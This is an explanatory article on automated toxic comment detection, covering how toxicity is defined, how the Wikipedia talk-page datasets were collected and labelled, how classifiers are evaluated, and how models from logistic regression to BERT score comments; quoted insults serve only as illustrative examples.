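# Automated detection of toxic online comments: the task, its main datasets and what classifiers learn

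## What does it mean to detect a toxic comment?

Toxic comment detection is the task of scoring a written comment for how rude, abusive or hostile readers would find it. The program that does this, called a classifier, assigns the text to a category, usually by giving it a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the comment is more likely to be toxic. News sites and social media platforms use classifiers because people post more comments than moderators can read, and social scientists use them to study hostility across millions of messages. Much of the field grew from the work of Jigsaw, a Google unit that has run a free scoring service, Perspective API, since 2017. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

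In *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, Markowitz and Taylor (2025) used Detoxify, an open classifier trained on comments from a contest Jigsaw ran in 2018, to score the toxicity of 110 million messages from Parler, a US social network that did little moderation. A message calling a named person "a lyin POS" (short for "piece of shit") scored 0.84, while "Time to boycott Amazon" scored 0.10. "Catch them and throw them all in prison" scored 0.51. That comment could be an ordinary call for law enforcement if "them" means a gang of fraudsters, but it is closer to a threat if "them" means the supporters of a political party. Detoxify scored the sentence without the context that would settle which. In part of their analysis, Markowitz and Taylor counted every score above 0.5 as toxic, so this comment would narrowly count as toxic.

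### Toxicity and the categories around it

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment on the home page of its Perspective API, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared definitions of harmful content in *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models* and argue that Jigsaw's describes only a comment's effect, while others name something to look for in the text, such as a slur or a targeted group. This is slightly overstated, since "rude" does describe the comment, but Jigsaw's definition doesn't list what counts as rude. The public definition also requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, whereas Jigsaw's instructions to annotators (the people who label comments) accepted either one alone, as Hartmann,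 Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. Whether toxic comments do drive people away is contested.

Several older categories overlap with toxicity. Hate speech attacks or demeans people as members of a group, such as a religious or ethnic one. The United Nations has a working definition along these lines, but international law has no agreed definition, as *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) notes. A personal attack is aimed at an individual. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) asked annotators to find personal attacks on Wikipedia, giving "you suck" as an example aimed at the recipient and "Bob sucks" as one aimed at a third party. Harassment is a wider term for conduct. A survey definition that Wulczyn and colleagues cite includes stalking and sustained campaigns, which nobody can recognise from one comment. Offensive language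 is hurtful, derogatory or obscene, so swearing may be enough. Incivility, the usual term in research on political debate, is an unnecessarily disrespectful tone towards a forum, its participants or its topics. Some researchers distinguish it from intolerance, which concerns content, so a courteous argument for taking the vote away from a minority is civil but intolerant.

A comment can fit some of these categories and not others. Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *"HOT" ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT to judge the comment "You are a traitor!!", addressed to a politician. ChatGPT classed it as offensive because "traitor" is derogatory, and as toxic because a disrespectful attack could make readers want to leave. It did not class the comment as hateful, because the target was one man and not a group. The comment would also count as a personal attack under the Wikipedia question, but by itself it is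 not a sustained campaign of harassment.

Human judges also distinguish between the categories, though less neatly. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues analysed 823 comments on political news. Five crowd workers had judged each comment for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. By majority vote, 374 comments fell into at least one category. Only 99 of these fell into all three, while 117 were offensive and toxic but not hateful, and 130 belonged to a single category. One comment asked how CNN's staff could "stomach this horse crap"; the workers found it offensive, but neither toxic nor hateful. Incivility and toxicity also overlap only partly on GitHub, where programmers share code. *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025) reports on 1,025 comments with some uncivil feature, all from threads that had turned toxic. Annotators called 47% of them toxic.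 The share was 85% for identity attacks and name-calling (though on only 26 comments) and 18% for impatience. A classifier trained on one of these categories may therefore be unreliable for measuring another.

### A rule to enforce or a reaction to predict

The task also depends on what the score is meant to measure. A platform with a written policy wants to know whether a comment breaks it. For Meta's products, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a given policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports policy lengths of 3,014 words at Bluesky, 9,412 at X, 10,643 at TikTok and 26,298 at Meta. A policy can also cover rudeness. Bluesky has a "rude" label, which its human moderators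 apply, while an automated system handles labels such as nudity. Until recently, a platform trained a classifier to apply its rules using thousands of labelled examples. With a large language model (LLM), a general text model that takes instructions in words, the platform can put its policy into the instructions and revise a rule by editing the text. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this approach.

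Perspective API scores how likely someone is to perceive a text as toxic, rather than whether the text breaks a policy. Jigsaw obtained the training labels by asking people to rate comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". This approach suits researchers who study readers. *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025), for example, uses Perspective to measure incivility in posts about climate change because the tool's definition of toxicity, based on whether a comment would make people leave a discussion, matches the disengagement under study. Predicting reactions also requires choosing whose reactions to predict. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more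 likely than others to call a random comment toxic. News publishers often combine the two approaches, using predicted reactions to select comments and having moderators apply the site's rules to them.

The instructions annotators receive can affect how much they agree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. They asked the first group whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Agreement was 0.20 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They asked the second group whether the post met the criteria for hate speech and provided detailed guidelines, and agreement was 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and agreement was 0.15. Asking about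 criteria therefore raised agreement only when annotators also had detailed guidelines. Jigsaw's one-sentence definition is much closer to what the third group had.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some people whether a forum comment had certain features and others whether it broke a rule against those same features. People were more likely to report a feature than to declare a violation. For comments, the average difference was under 8 percentage points, and only 3.5% of individual comments received significantly different judgements, compared with 37.8% of the pictures in a parallel test on school meals. The paper names Perspective as a system with this weakness. The experiment did not ask about readers' reactions, so it is only indirect evidence about Perspective, but it suggests that a site which treats descriptive scores as rulings will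 find somewhat more violations than its moderators would.

### Uses of a score

The bluntest use of a toxicity score is to block every comment that scores above a set limit. Coral, a comment system for news sites, offered a plug-in of this kind based on Perspective. Coral's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments* gives 0.8 as the default limit. According to Coral's *Toxic Comments*, though, the software first warned the writer and let them rephrase. If the new version still scored too high, the software held it for a moderator, who saw the score and decided whether to publish the comment.

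How many comments a site should queue for review depends on how many moderators it has. ModsysML's *Google*, a software maker's copy of notes from Jigsaw's documentation, suggests that a site with few moderators might hold only comments that score 0.9 or more. A publisher with a large team might read everything and spend extra time on comments that score from 0.3 to 0.7, where the classifier is unsure. The same notes advise against fully automated moderation. Sites can also use scores to rank comments, so that moderators see the most urgent reports first or readers can hide comments they don't want to see.

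The remaining use is measurement, in which nobody acts on the individual comment. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers tested it against other classifiers or benchmarks. In 140, they used it to study online discussion (50 papers), remove toxic text from the training data of language models (29), or score what such models write or the prompts given to them (61). A mistaken warning delays the writer by a few seconds and a mistaken block silences them, while a measurement error is averaged with other scores and may go unnoticed.

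### How to judge a classifier

The meaning of a toxicity score depends on the labels used to train the classifier, as Wulczyn and colleagues explain. If seven of ten annotators call a comment an attack, a classifier can learn from the vote share, 0.7, and its score then predicts the fraction of annotators who would object. It can also learn from the majority label, "attack", in which case its score is the probability that most annotators would object. Scores are easy to misread as degrees of severity, but in both cases 0.9 does not mean a worse insult than 0.6. In its documentation, Jigsaw favours the first interpretation, so 0.9 means that nine people in ten would object. Hartmann and colleagues caution that Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real forum, and that the scores do not correspond to agreement among annotators.

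The example below illustrates the standard measures of performance. Its ten comments and their labels and scores are invented.

| Comment | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| You are a worthless idiot | toxic | 0.96 |
| Shut up, you pathetic liar | toxic | 0.88 |
| Damn, that is one hell of a photo | not toxic | 0.81 |
| Only a fool would believe this | toxic | 0.64 |
| This article is rubbish | not toxic | 0.47 |
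| I suppose thinking is hard for some of us | toxic | 0.33 |
| I disagree with the second paragraph | not toxic | 0.22 |
| Where did you find that figure? | not toxic | 0.15 |
| Please add a source | not toxic | 0.08 |
| Thanks for the quick reply | not toxic | 0.03 |

Prevalence is the share of comments in a collection that are toxic, here 4 in 10, or 40%. The threshold is the score above which the software flags a comment. With a threshold of 0.8, it flags the first three. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are labelled toxic, here two of three, or 67%. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the software flags, here two of four, or 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags, here one of six, or 17%. If the site lowers the threshold to 0.4, the software flags five comments. Recall rises to 75%, but the false-positive rate doubles to 33%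 and precision falls to 60%. Liu and colleagues choose their threshold on a separate sample of labelled content, either to meet a target for precision and recall or to reflect how serious false positives are relative to missed toxic content.

ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random non-toxic one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The four toxic and six non-toxic comments make 24 pairs. The toxic comment has the higher score in 21 of them, so the ROC AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. In two of the other three pairs, the swearing about the photo scores higher than a toxic comment. In the third, the complaint about the article scores higher than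 the sarcastic remark about thinking.

All these figures depend on the labels. If the annotators had labelled "Only a fool would believe this" acceptable, recall at the 0.8 threshold would be 67% instead of 50%, with no change in any score. Precision also depends on prevalence, and real prevalence is far below 40%. Wulczyn and colleagues found personal attacks in 0.9% of a random sample of Wikipedia discussion comments. Majumdar and colleagues judged that 2.7% of random Bluesky posts breached the site's policy, which covers nudity and violence as well as rudeness. On those posts, Bluesky's own moderation had a precision of 100% and a recall of 12%, while the best model in the comparison had a precision of 55% and a recall of 67%. The better choice for a site depends on whether its operators are more concerned about wrongful flags or missed violations.

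### Detection before 2017

The simplest detector is a word list, which flags any comment that contains a listed term, whether the comment is an insult, a quotation or a joke. Lists are still in use, and Markowitz and Taylor identified hate speech on Parler with one of 1,598 terms. Machine learning can use more of the text. Wulczyn and colleagues trace its use against harassment to a 2009 paper by Yin and colleagues, who trained a classifier on the sentiment and context of messages. Sood and colleagues then looked for personal insults on Yahoo's news site Buzz. Dinakar and colleagues, studying cyberbullying in YouTube comments, trained separate classifiers for attacks on sexual orientation, race and intelligence. Cheng and colleagues predicted which users of news sites would be banned. The most direct forerunner of the Wikipedia work was by Nobata and colleagues, who studied a very large set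 of comments from Yahoo Finance and Yahoo News. They found that simple n-grams, runs of n neighbouring letters or words, worked better than hand-made word lists or grammatical analysis. Few researchers could build on such results because public data were scarce. In early 2017 Wulczyn and colleagues knew of only four relevant open datasets, one of them a collection of insults that the company Impermium had released through the competition site Kaggle.

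## How were the Wikipedia comments collected and labelled?

In early 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, and Jigsaw released more than 100,000 labelled comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and message each other. The two had begun working together a year earlier, after a survey of editors. About 38% of respondents had experienced harassment, according to a Foundation blog post, and over half of these felt less motivated to contribute afterwards. Editors chose whether to answer, so the figures may not hold for editors in general. Wikipedia suited a study of abuse because it has a clear rule against personal attacks and most of its discussion history is public. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn and colleagues had crowd workers label a small part of that history, trained a classifier on the labels and used it to score the rest.

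### From page edits to comments

A talk page is one long text that anyone can edit, and writers mark off their contributions by convention, for example by indenting a reply and signing it. Collecting comments from the current pages would miss much of the abuse, because editors usually remove personal attacks quickly and many users clear their own talk pages once they have read the messages. Hua, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2018), in *WikiConv*, later scored Wikipedia comments with Perspective and found that nearly 33% of toxic comments and over 82% of severely toxic ones were deleted within a day by someone other than the writer.

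Wulczyn and colleagues collected the comments from Wikipedia's revision history, which keeps a version of each page after every edit. A program compared each version with the one before it, treated the added text as a comment and removed the formatting code. If someone posts an insult at 10:00 and an administrator removes it at 10:05, the insult still appears as the difference between the 10:00 version and the previous one.

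The method has some flaws. When a user rewords an old comment, the added words count as a new comment, even if they are only a fragment. Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues (2020), in *WAC*, point out that when a user replies in several discussions with a single edit, the replies are merged into one comment. They matched the labelled comments to the separate messages in Hua and colleagues' reconstruction, and in about 36% of cases more than one message came from the same edit. An annotator may therefore have judged a polite reply and an insult as one comment. Some attacks, which may well include some of the worst, are missing because administrators can strike a revision from the public record if it contains a personal attack.

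The history that Wulczyn and colleagues downloaded in January 2016 contained 95.1 million additions to article and user talk pages, many of which were not conversation. They first removed posts by bots, programs that post automatically, which left 75.7 million. Human editors also paste in standard administrative notices, so they then filtered out the most common templates, which left 63.4 million comments dating from 2004 to 2015. Nearly all the entries removed in the second step were on user talk pages, which lost about half of their original entries over the two steps.

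### Two samples

Wulczyn and colleagues first drew a random sample of 37,611 comments. Annotators found personal attacks in 0.9% of them, which is a fair estimate of how common attacks are on Wikipedia but gives only about 340 examples of attacks for training a classifier. For the second sample, the researchers found users whom administrators had blocked for personal attacks, and took five comments that each user made around the time of each block. The numbers of attacks below are calculated from the published percentages.

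| Sample | Comments | Share labelled as attacks | Number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37,611 | 0.9% | about 340 |
| Around a block | 78,126 | 16.9% | about 13,200 |
| Both | 115,737 | 11.7% | about 13,500 |

Attacks are about thirteen times as common in the combined set as on Wikipedia itself, so the 11.7% figure doesn't measure how often Wikipedia's users attack each other. A classifier will also have higher precision on this set than on ordinary comments. The researchers added the second sample because finding 13,500 attacks by random sampling would have meant labelling about 1.5 million comments. That sample also includes tens of thousands of harmless comments by the same users, so a classifier can't do well just by recognising the topics or style of blocked users.

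The drawback is that more than 97% of the attacks come from users whom administrators had already caught. Hostility that administrators tend to overlook, such as a condescending remark from a respected editor, will mostly appear in the random sample, which contains few attacks of any kind. In its post, the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledges that the research covered only "egregious and easily identifiable" attacks and that the model was not very good at identifying threats.

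### The question and the annotators

Wulczyn and colleagues asked annotators, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Annotators could answer that it contained an attack on the recipient, an attack on a third party, a report or quotation of an attack, another kind of attack, or none. The study did not use the details about targets. The researchers tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and chose the one that produced the most agreement between annotators. This is a reasonable way to find a clear question, but the clearest wording may not be the closest to Wikipedia's own policy.

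The annotators worked through CrowdFlower, a company that distributed small paid tasks online. Each first took a ten-question test, drawn from a set the researchers had written with a balance of attacks and harmless comments. Anyone who scored below 70% had to leave, which excluded about 2% of contributors. Robert Munro (2017) of CrowdFlower, replying to a critic who thought the checks ended there, explained that one in ten of the later questions was also a hidden test. Workers could continue only as long as they kept answering these correctly, and the full set of test questions probably ran to hundreds or thousands. Munro concludes that deliberately bad answers are very unlikely to have affected the data. However, the tests do not guard against a bias that most workers share, and the researchers decided which answers were correct.

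At least ten people labelled each comment; three to five is more usual, according to Munro. The researchers then discarded answers in which one worker had marked a comment as both an attack and harmless, and dropped comments that most workers said were not in English. In all, 4,053 workers made over a million judgements, or roughly 285 each. Harmless comments received the same scrutiny as abusive ones, which Cécillon and colleagues count as an advantage over datasets built from moderators' flags, where any abuse the moderators missed is labelled harmless.

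Wulczyn and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which suits data where different people label different comments. Alpha is 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>. For yes-or-no labels, D<sub>o</sub> is how often two judgements of the same comment differ, and D<sub>e</sub> is how often two judgements drawn at random from all comments would differ. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Here it was 0.45, so annotators disagreed 55% as often as expected by chance.

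If, for example, 15% of all judgements were "attack", two judgements drawn at random would differ 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of the time. With an alpha of 0.45, two judgements of the same comment would differ in about 14% of cases. This rate is low because most comments are plainly harmless and leave little to disagree about. Munro calls 0.45 good agreement, and Wulczyn and colleagues say it is in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour. But it is less than halfway from chance to unanimity, and the researchers report that most comments did not get a unanimous verdict.

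### Majority labels and vote shares

The ten judgements of each comment have to be combined into one training target. If seven of the ten annotators see an attack, the majority label gives a target of 1, the same as if all ten had, while the vote share gives 0.7.

The choice affects training through the loss, the penalty that a classifier's training procedure tries to reduce. Wulczyn and colleagues used cross-entropy. For a target y and a score p it is

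loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

With the majority label, y = 1, and the loss keeps falling as the score rises, from 0.36 at a score of 0.7 to 0.05 at 0.95. With the vote share, y = 0.7, and the loss is lowest at a score of 0.7, where it is 0.61. It rises to 0.93 at a score of 0.95. Training on majority labels therefore rewards a confident score on a disputed comment, which training on vote shares would penalise.

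The researchers tested both targets with logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each n-gram in the comment, and a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network that can also combine n-grams. The n-grams were either one or two words long or one to five characters long. The researchers used 60 per cent of the labelled comments for training and split the rest equally between tuning and final tests. The table gives results on the tuning part. ROC AUC measures how well the scores match the majority labels, and Spearman correlation measures how closely the ranking of comments by score matches their ranking by vote share. Both are multiplied by 100, so a perfect ranking gives 100.

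| Model | N-grams | ROC AUC, majority labels | ROC AUC, vote shares | Spearman, majority labels | Spearman, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | word | 94.62 | 95.55 | 53.16 | 65.20 |
| Logistic regression | character | 96.18 | 96.24 | 59.20 | 66.68 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | word | 95.25 | 96.15 | 56.11 | 66.33 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | character | 95.90 | 96.59 | 58.77 | 68.17 |

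Models based on short character sequences outperformed word-based models in every comparison. Wulczyn and colleagues suspect that this is because people often misspell or disguise swear words. A word-based model treats a misspelt insult as a new word, even though it shares most of its short character sequences with the correct spelling.

Models trained on vote shares also did better than those trained on majority labels in every comparison. Their gain of 7 to 12 points in Spearman correlation is unsurprising, since the other models were not trained on the vote shares. The gain in ROC AUC is more interesting, because it measures how well the models predict the majority label itself. One likely reason for it is that majority labels exaggerate small differences. A comment with six votes out of ten and a comment with four get opposite labels, although another ten annotators might easily have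 reversed them. However, the gain in ROC AUC is always under one point, and for logistic regression on characters it is only 0.06, too small to mean much without an estimate of the error.

Later work on other tasks supports a modest version of the result. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared the two targets on judgements about politeness, logical inference and ambiguous photographs. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on inference and did not change significantly on the other two. The distance between the predictions and the spread of the annotators' votes shrank by 13% to 32% across all three. The results were less encouraging in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments. Training on vote shares hardly improved the overall fit to the annotators' votes, and mainly changed which comments the model fitted more closely.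 The resulting models were only slightly better than a word-count baseline at telling disputed comments from unanimous ones.

Vote shares are also coarse when each comment has few annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) explains that in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts with three annotators each, a two-to-one split becomes 0.67 and 0.33, with no finer gradation possible. Ten annotators allow eleven values, but the task may not need that many annotators. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) relabelled 1,983 comments from Jigsaw's later Kaggle challenge and concluded that five annotations per comment were enough to capture the meaningful patterns of disagreement.

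### How many annotators is the classifier worth?

A ROC AUC of 96 is hard to interpret when annotators disagree. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore measured how well one group of annotators could predict another group's verdict. They took 8,000 comments, half from each sample, and collected 20 judgements of each comment. For each comment, they randomly chose ten judgements and treated their combined verdict as the truth. They then averaged between one and ten of the remaining judgements to make a prediction. They repeated the process 25 times and scored the classifier against the same verdicts.

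| Source of the prediction | ROC AUC | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 annotator | 88.54 | 53.58 |
| 3 annotators | 95.49 | 64.75 |
| 5 annotators | 97.13 | 68.27 |
| 10 annotators | 98.53 | 71.11 |
| Classifier | 97.19 | 66.02 |

The classifier beat three pooled annotators on both ROC AUC and Spearman correlation. It roughly matched five on ROC AUC but fell short of five on Spearman correlation, where the order of disputed comments matters more. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier. Three yes-or-no votes can produce only four different averages, so many comments tie, and ROC AUC counts each tie between an attack and a harmless comment as half a mistake. The classifier's finely graded scores rarely tie. The test also treats the crowd's verdict as correct, so the classifier benefits when it makes the same errors as the crowd workers.

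The classifier was good enough for the researchers' purpose, which was to label 63 million comments at little cost. To turn its scores into counts of attacks, they chose a threshold of 0.425, where precision and recall on random comments were both 0.63. When the two are equal, the classifier flags as many harmless comments as it misses attacks. In 100,000 random comments, of which about 900 are attacks, it would find 567 attacks, miss 333 and wrongly flag another 333. The total number of flags would match the number of attacks, although more than a third of the flags would be wrong. Because the classifier was trained on the share of annotators who considered a comment an attack, it flagged a comment when it predicted that about 43% of them would do so, slightly less than a majority.

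The errors might cancel out over all comments but not within a particular group. To check this, Wulczyn and colleagues compared the classifier's rates with human labels for comments from different years, from users with and without accounts, from newer and more established editors, and with and without the word "thank", an important feature of the model. They judged the estimates accurate enough to compare such groups.

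### What the scores showed about attacks

The analysis covered 2.2 million comments from 2015. Unregistered users, whose edits appear under an IP address, wrote about 9% of them. Of their comments, 3.1% were attacks, compared with 0.5% for registered users. But registered users wrote so many more comments that they made 67% of the attacks, by the Wikimedia Foundation's count. Requiring everyone to register would therefore not prevent most attacks, even if every unregistered attacker gave up instead of opening an account.

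Both infrequent and frequent commenters wrote many of the attacks. People who made about five comments or fewer in the year wrote 15% of all comments but almost half of the attacks. Users with more than 100 comments, almost all of them registered, wrote 30% of the attacks. Almost 80% of attacks came from over 9,000 users who wrote fewer than five attacks each. Another 34 users wrote more than 20 each and accounted for almost 9%, so moderators could reduce attacks somewhat by dealing with very few people.

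This last figure needs some caution, because Wulczyn and colleagues checked the classifier's rates for groups of comments, not for single users. At its false-positive rate of 0.34%, an entirely civil editor who wrote 6,000 comments in a year would get about 20 false flags, so some of the 34 users may have been included because they commented a lot rather than because they were abusive.

Few attacks led to a sanction. Within seven days, 11.3% of flagged comments were followed by a warning to the writer or a block. Since only 63% of flagged comments were real attacks, Wulczyn and colleagues divided by 0.63 to estimate that 17.9% of attacks were followed by a sanction. This assumes that no falsely flagged comment was followed by one. Repeated attacks raised the chance of a response, but moderators acted against only 60% of users with four or more attacks, according to the blog post.

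The 17.9% figure leaves out deletions, so it does not show that Wikipedia's editors ignored the other attacks. Hua and colleagues, who included two of the three researchers behind *Ex Machina*, pointed this out when they reported how many toxic comments disappear within a day. The two studies are not directly comparable, because *Ex Machina* counted personal attacks and Hua and colleagues counted comments that Perspective scored as toxic. Together they suggest that editors often removed the abuse without acting against the person who wrote it.

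Attacks also clustered. Wulczyn and colleagues found that 15.6% of the comments immediately before or after an attack on the same page were attacks too, compared with 0.7% of those next to harmless comments. They suggest that one attack may provoke another, in which case early moderation could prevent several. But a single angry user posting twice in a row would produce the same pattern, as would a page on a contentious subject.

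### Attack, aggression and toxicity

The project, known as Wikipedia Detox, eventually released three sets of labels. *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, the release page for personal attacks, provides the workers' individual labels and some demographic data about each worker, so researchers can combine the separate judgements in their own way. The table gives the sizes and shares that Cécillon and colleagues report.

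| Label set | Comments | Share abusive | Form of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attack | 115,864 | 13.4% | yes or no, with the type of attack |
| Aggression | 115,864 | 14.7% | yes or no, and a score from −2 to 2 |
| Toxicity | 159,686 | 11.5% | yes or no, and a score from −2 to 2 |

The attack and aggression labels cover the same comments, and about 77,000 comments appear in all three sets. The 13.4% for attacks is higher than the 11.7% in *Ex Machina*. Neither paper explains the gap, but counting five-to-five ties as attacks would give a higher percentage.

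Cécillon and colleagues report the definition of aggression as a malicious remark to a person or group about characteristics such as religion, nationality or gender. The toxicity question differs more from the attack question. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) reproduces its wording. Annotators rated each comment on five levels. A "toxic" comment was "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable" and "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". A "very toxic" comment was very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, and very likely to make the annotator leave. "Neither" was the middle level, and the two healthy levels described civil or helpful comments that would make the annotator want to continue.

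Annotators answer the attack question by looking for something in the text, but for the toxicity question they also have to imagine taking part in the discussion and wanting to leave it. A toxic comment does not need a victim, so a rant about nobody in particular can be toxic without being an attack. The wording of the toxicity question links rudeness with wanting to leave, unlike the either-or instructions that Hartmann and colleagues describe. Some comments therefore have no obvious place on the scale, such as a rude remark that the annotator would happily stay to answer.

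The three sets of labels may differ less in practice than the questions put to annotators. Cécillon and colleagues turned Perspective's toxicity scores into yes-or-no labels and compared them with each set. On the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, Perspective scored 88 out of 100 for toxicity, 86 for attacks and 85 for aggression. They suggest that Perspective may detect abuse more generally rather than distinguish between the three. The sampling could also explain the similar scores. Most of the abusive comments came from sampling around blocks for personal attacks, so many of the comments that annotators called toxic were probably personal attacks as well.

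## How do the classifiers work, and what did the Kaggle challenge test?

Logistic regression is the simplest standard way to turn a comment into a score, and it is one of the two designs that Wulczyn and colleagues tried on the Wikipedia labels. Later designs represent the text in more complex ways, but most end with the same calculation.

### Logistic regression over n-grams

The program starts by listing the n-grams in the comment. Each n-gram has a weight, which is positive if the n-gram counts as evidence of toxicity and negative if it counts against. The program adds these weights to a base value, which is usually well below zero because most comments are harmless. The sum, z, can be any number, and a function called the sigmoid turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

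score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a large positive sum gives a score near 1, and a large negative sum gives a score near 0. Suppose a classifier uses single words, with a base value of −3 and weights of +4 for "idiot", +0.5 for "you", −1.5 for "thank" and 0 for all other words.

| Comment | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| thank you | −3 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −4 | 0.02 |
| you idiot | −3 + 0.5 + 4 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
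| thank you, idiot | −3 − 1.5 + 0.5 + 4 = 0 | 0.50 |
| you are not an idiot | −3 + 0.5 + 4 = 1.5 | 0.82 |

The last two comments show the limits of adding up single words. Sarcastic thanks lower the score here, even though they do not make the insult milder. "You are not an idiot" gets the same score as "you idiot" because the sum ignores word order and "not" has no weight of its own. Longer n-grams help somewhat, since "not an idiot" can have a negative weight that offsets "idiot". But longer n-grams appear in fewer training comments, so their weights are less reliable.

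The weights come from training. The program typically starts with all of them at zero, scores a labelled comment and compares the score with the target, which is 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for a harmless one. If the program is reducing the cross-entropy loss, it then changes the weight of every n-gram in the comment by

step size × (target − score).

For "you idiot", the target is 1 and the score is 0.82, so with a step size of 0.1 the weights of both words rise by 0.018, even though "you" isn't the insult. Training on harmless comments that contain "you" brings its weight back down, but few harmless comments contain "idiot". After many passes through the data, the weights settle where the upward and downward corrections balance.

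A classifier can still give "you" a positive weight. Rastogi, Mofid and Hsiao (2020), in *Can We Achieve More with Less?*, trained a logistic regression on a small sample of labelled Wikipedia comments and found that "you" had the same low weight as some slurs. They suggest this is because "you" often appears in the same sentence as an insult.

Two refinements are common. Rastogi and colleagues used TF-IDF, which raises an n-gram's value if it is frequent in the comment and lowers it if it is frequent in the whole collection, so "the" counts for little. NB-SVM, a popular baseline for sorting texts into categories, multiplies each n-gram's value by a number based on how much more often it occurs in toxic comments than in harmless ones, then fits the weights. Both methods still add up each n-gram's contribution, so a researcher can see which n-grams produced a score.

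### Word vectors and neural networks

A logistic regression on words has a separate weight for each word, so it learns nothing about "moron" from training comments that contain "idiot". Word vectors, also called embeddings, reduce this problem. A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, calculated from a large collection of unlabelled text so that words with similar neighbours get similar numbers. If "idiot" and "moron" have similar vectors, a classifier trained on comments with "idiot" will tend to flag "moron" as well. The fastText method also uses fragments of each word, so it can give a misspelt insult a vector close to that of the correct spelling.

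A neural network then combines the vectors. A convolutional network applies small filters to every run of, say, three neighbouring words. Each filter gives a high value when the run resembles a pattern learned in training, and the network keeps each filter's highest value, wherever in the comment it occurred. This is similar to looking for n-grams, except that a filter for "you stupid idiot" can also respond to "you dumb moron".

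A recurrent network processes the words in order and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each one. An earlier "not" can therefore change the effect of a later "idiot". In long comments, the influence of early words tends to fade. Two kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the simpler GRU, counter this with gates that control how much of the old state to keep at each step. A bidirectional network also processes the comment from end to beginning. An attention layer can then give each position a weight, so that one short insult has a large effect on the score of a long comment. The final step is again a weighted sum and a sigmoid, but the sum is over the network's outputs instead of n-grams.

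These additions improved the results only slightly. In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) compared the designs on the six labels of Jigsaw's Kaggle challenge, described later in this section. The table gives averages over the labels for some of their models. F1 is the F-measure, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | ROC AUC |
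|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, word n-grams | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.747 | 0.962 |
| Logistic regression, character n-grams | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.776 | 0.975 |
| Convolutional network, fastText vectors | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.776 | 0.981 |
| Bidirectional GRU with attention, fastText vectors | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.783 | 0.983 |

Switching the logistic regression from words to character n-grams raised its F1 by 0.029, and the best neural network scored only 0.007 higher than that. Character n-grams seem to capture much of what networks gain from word vectors, at least on Wikipedia, where many toxic comments contain an obvious insult or swear word, though its spelling may vary.

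### Pre-trained transformers and Detoxify

The word vectors described above are the same in every sentence. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of "wasted", which can mean squandered or drunk. A transformer instead calculates a new vector for each word from the whole comment, so "wasted" has different vectors in "you wasted my time" and "he got wasted". For each word, the network assigns weights adding up to 1 to all the words in the comment and mixes their vectors in those proportions. It repeats this in several layers. The standard version of BERT, a transformer Google introduced in 2018, has twelve.

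Developers train BERT in two stages. In pre-training, they hide some of the words in a huge collection of unlabelled text and train the network to predict them from the words on both sides. In fine-tuning, they add a final weighted sum and sigmoid for each label and continue training on labelled comments. The network has already learned much about English from the unlabelled text, so it only has to learn the task from the labelled comments.

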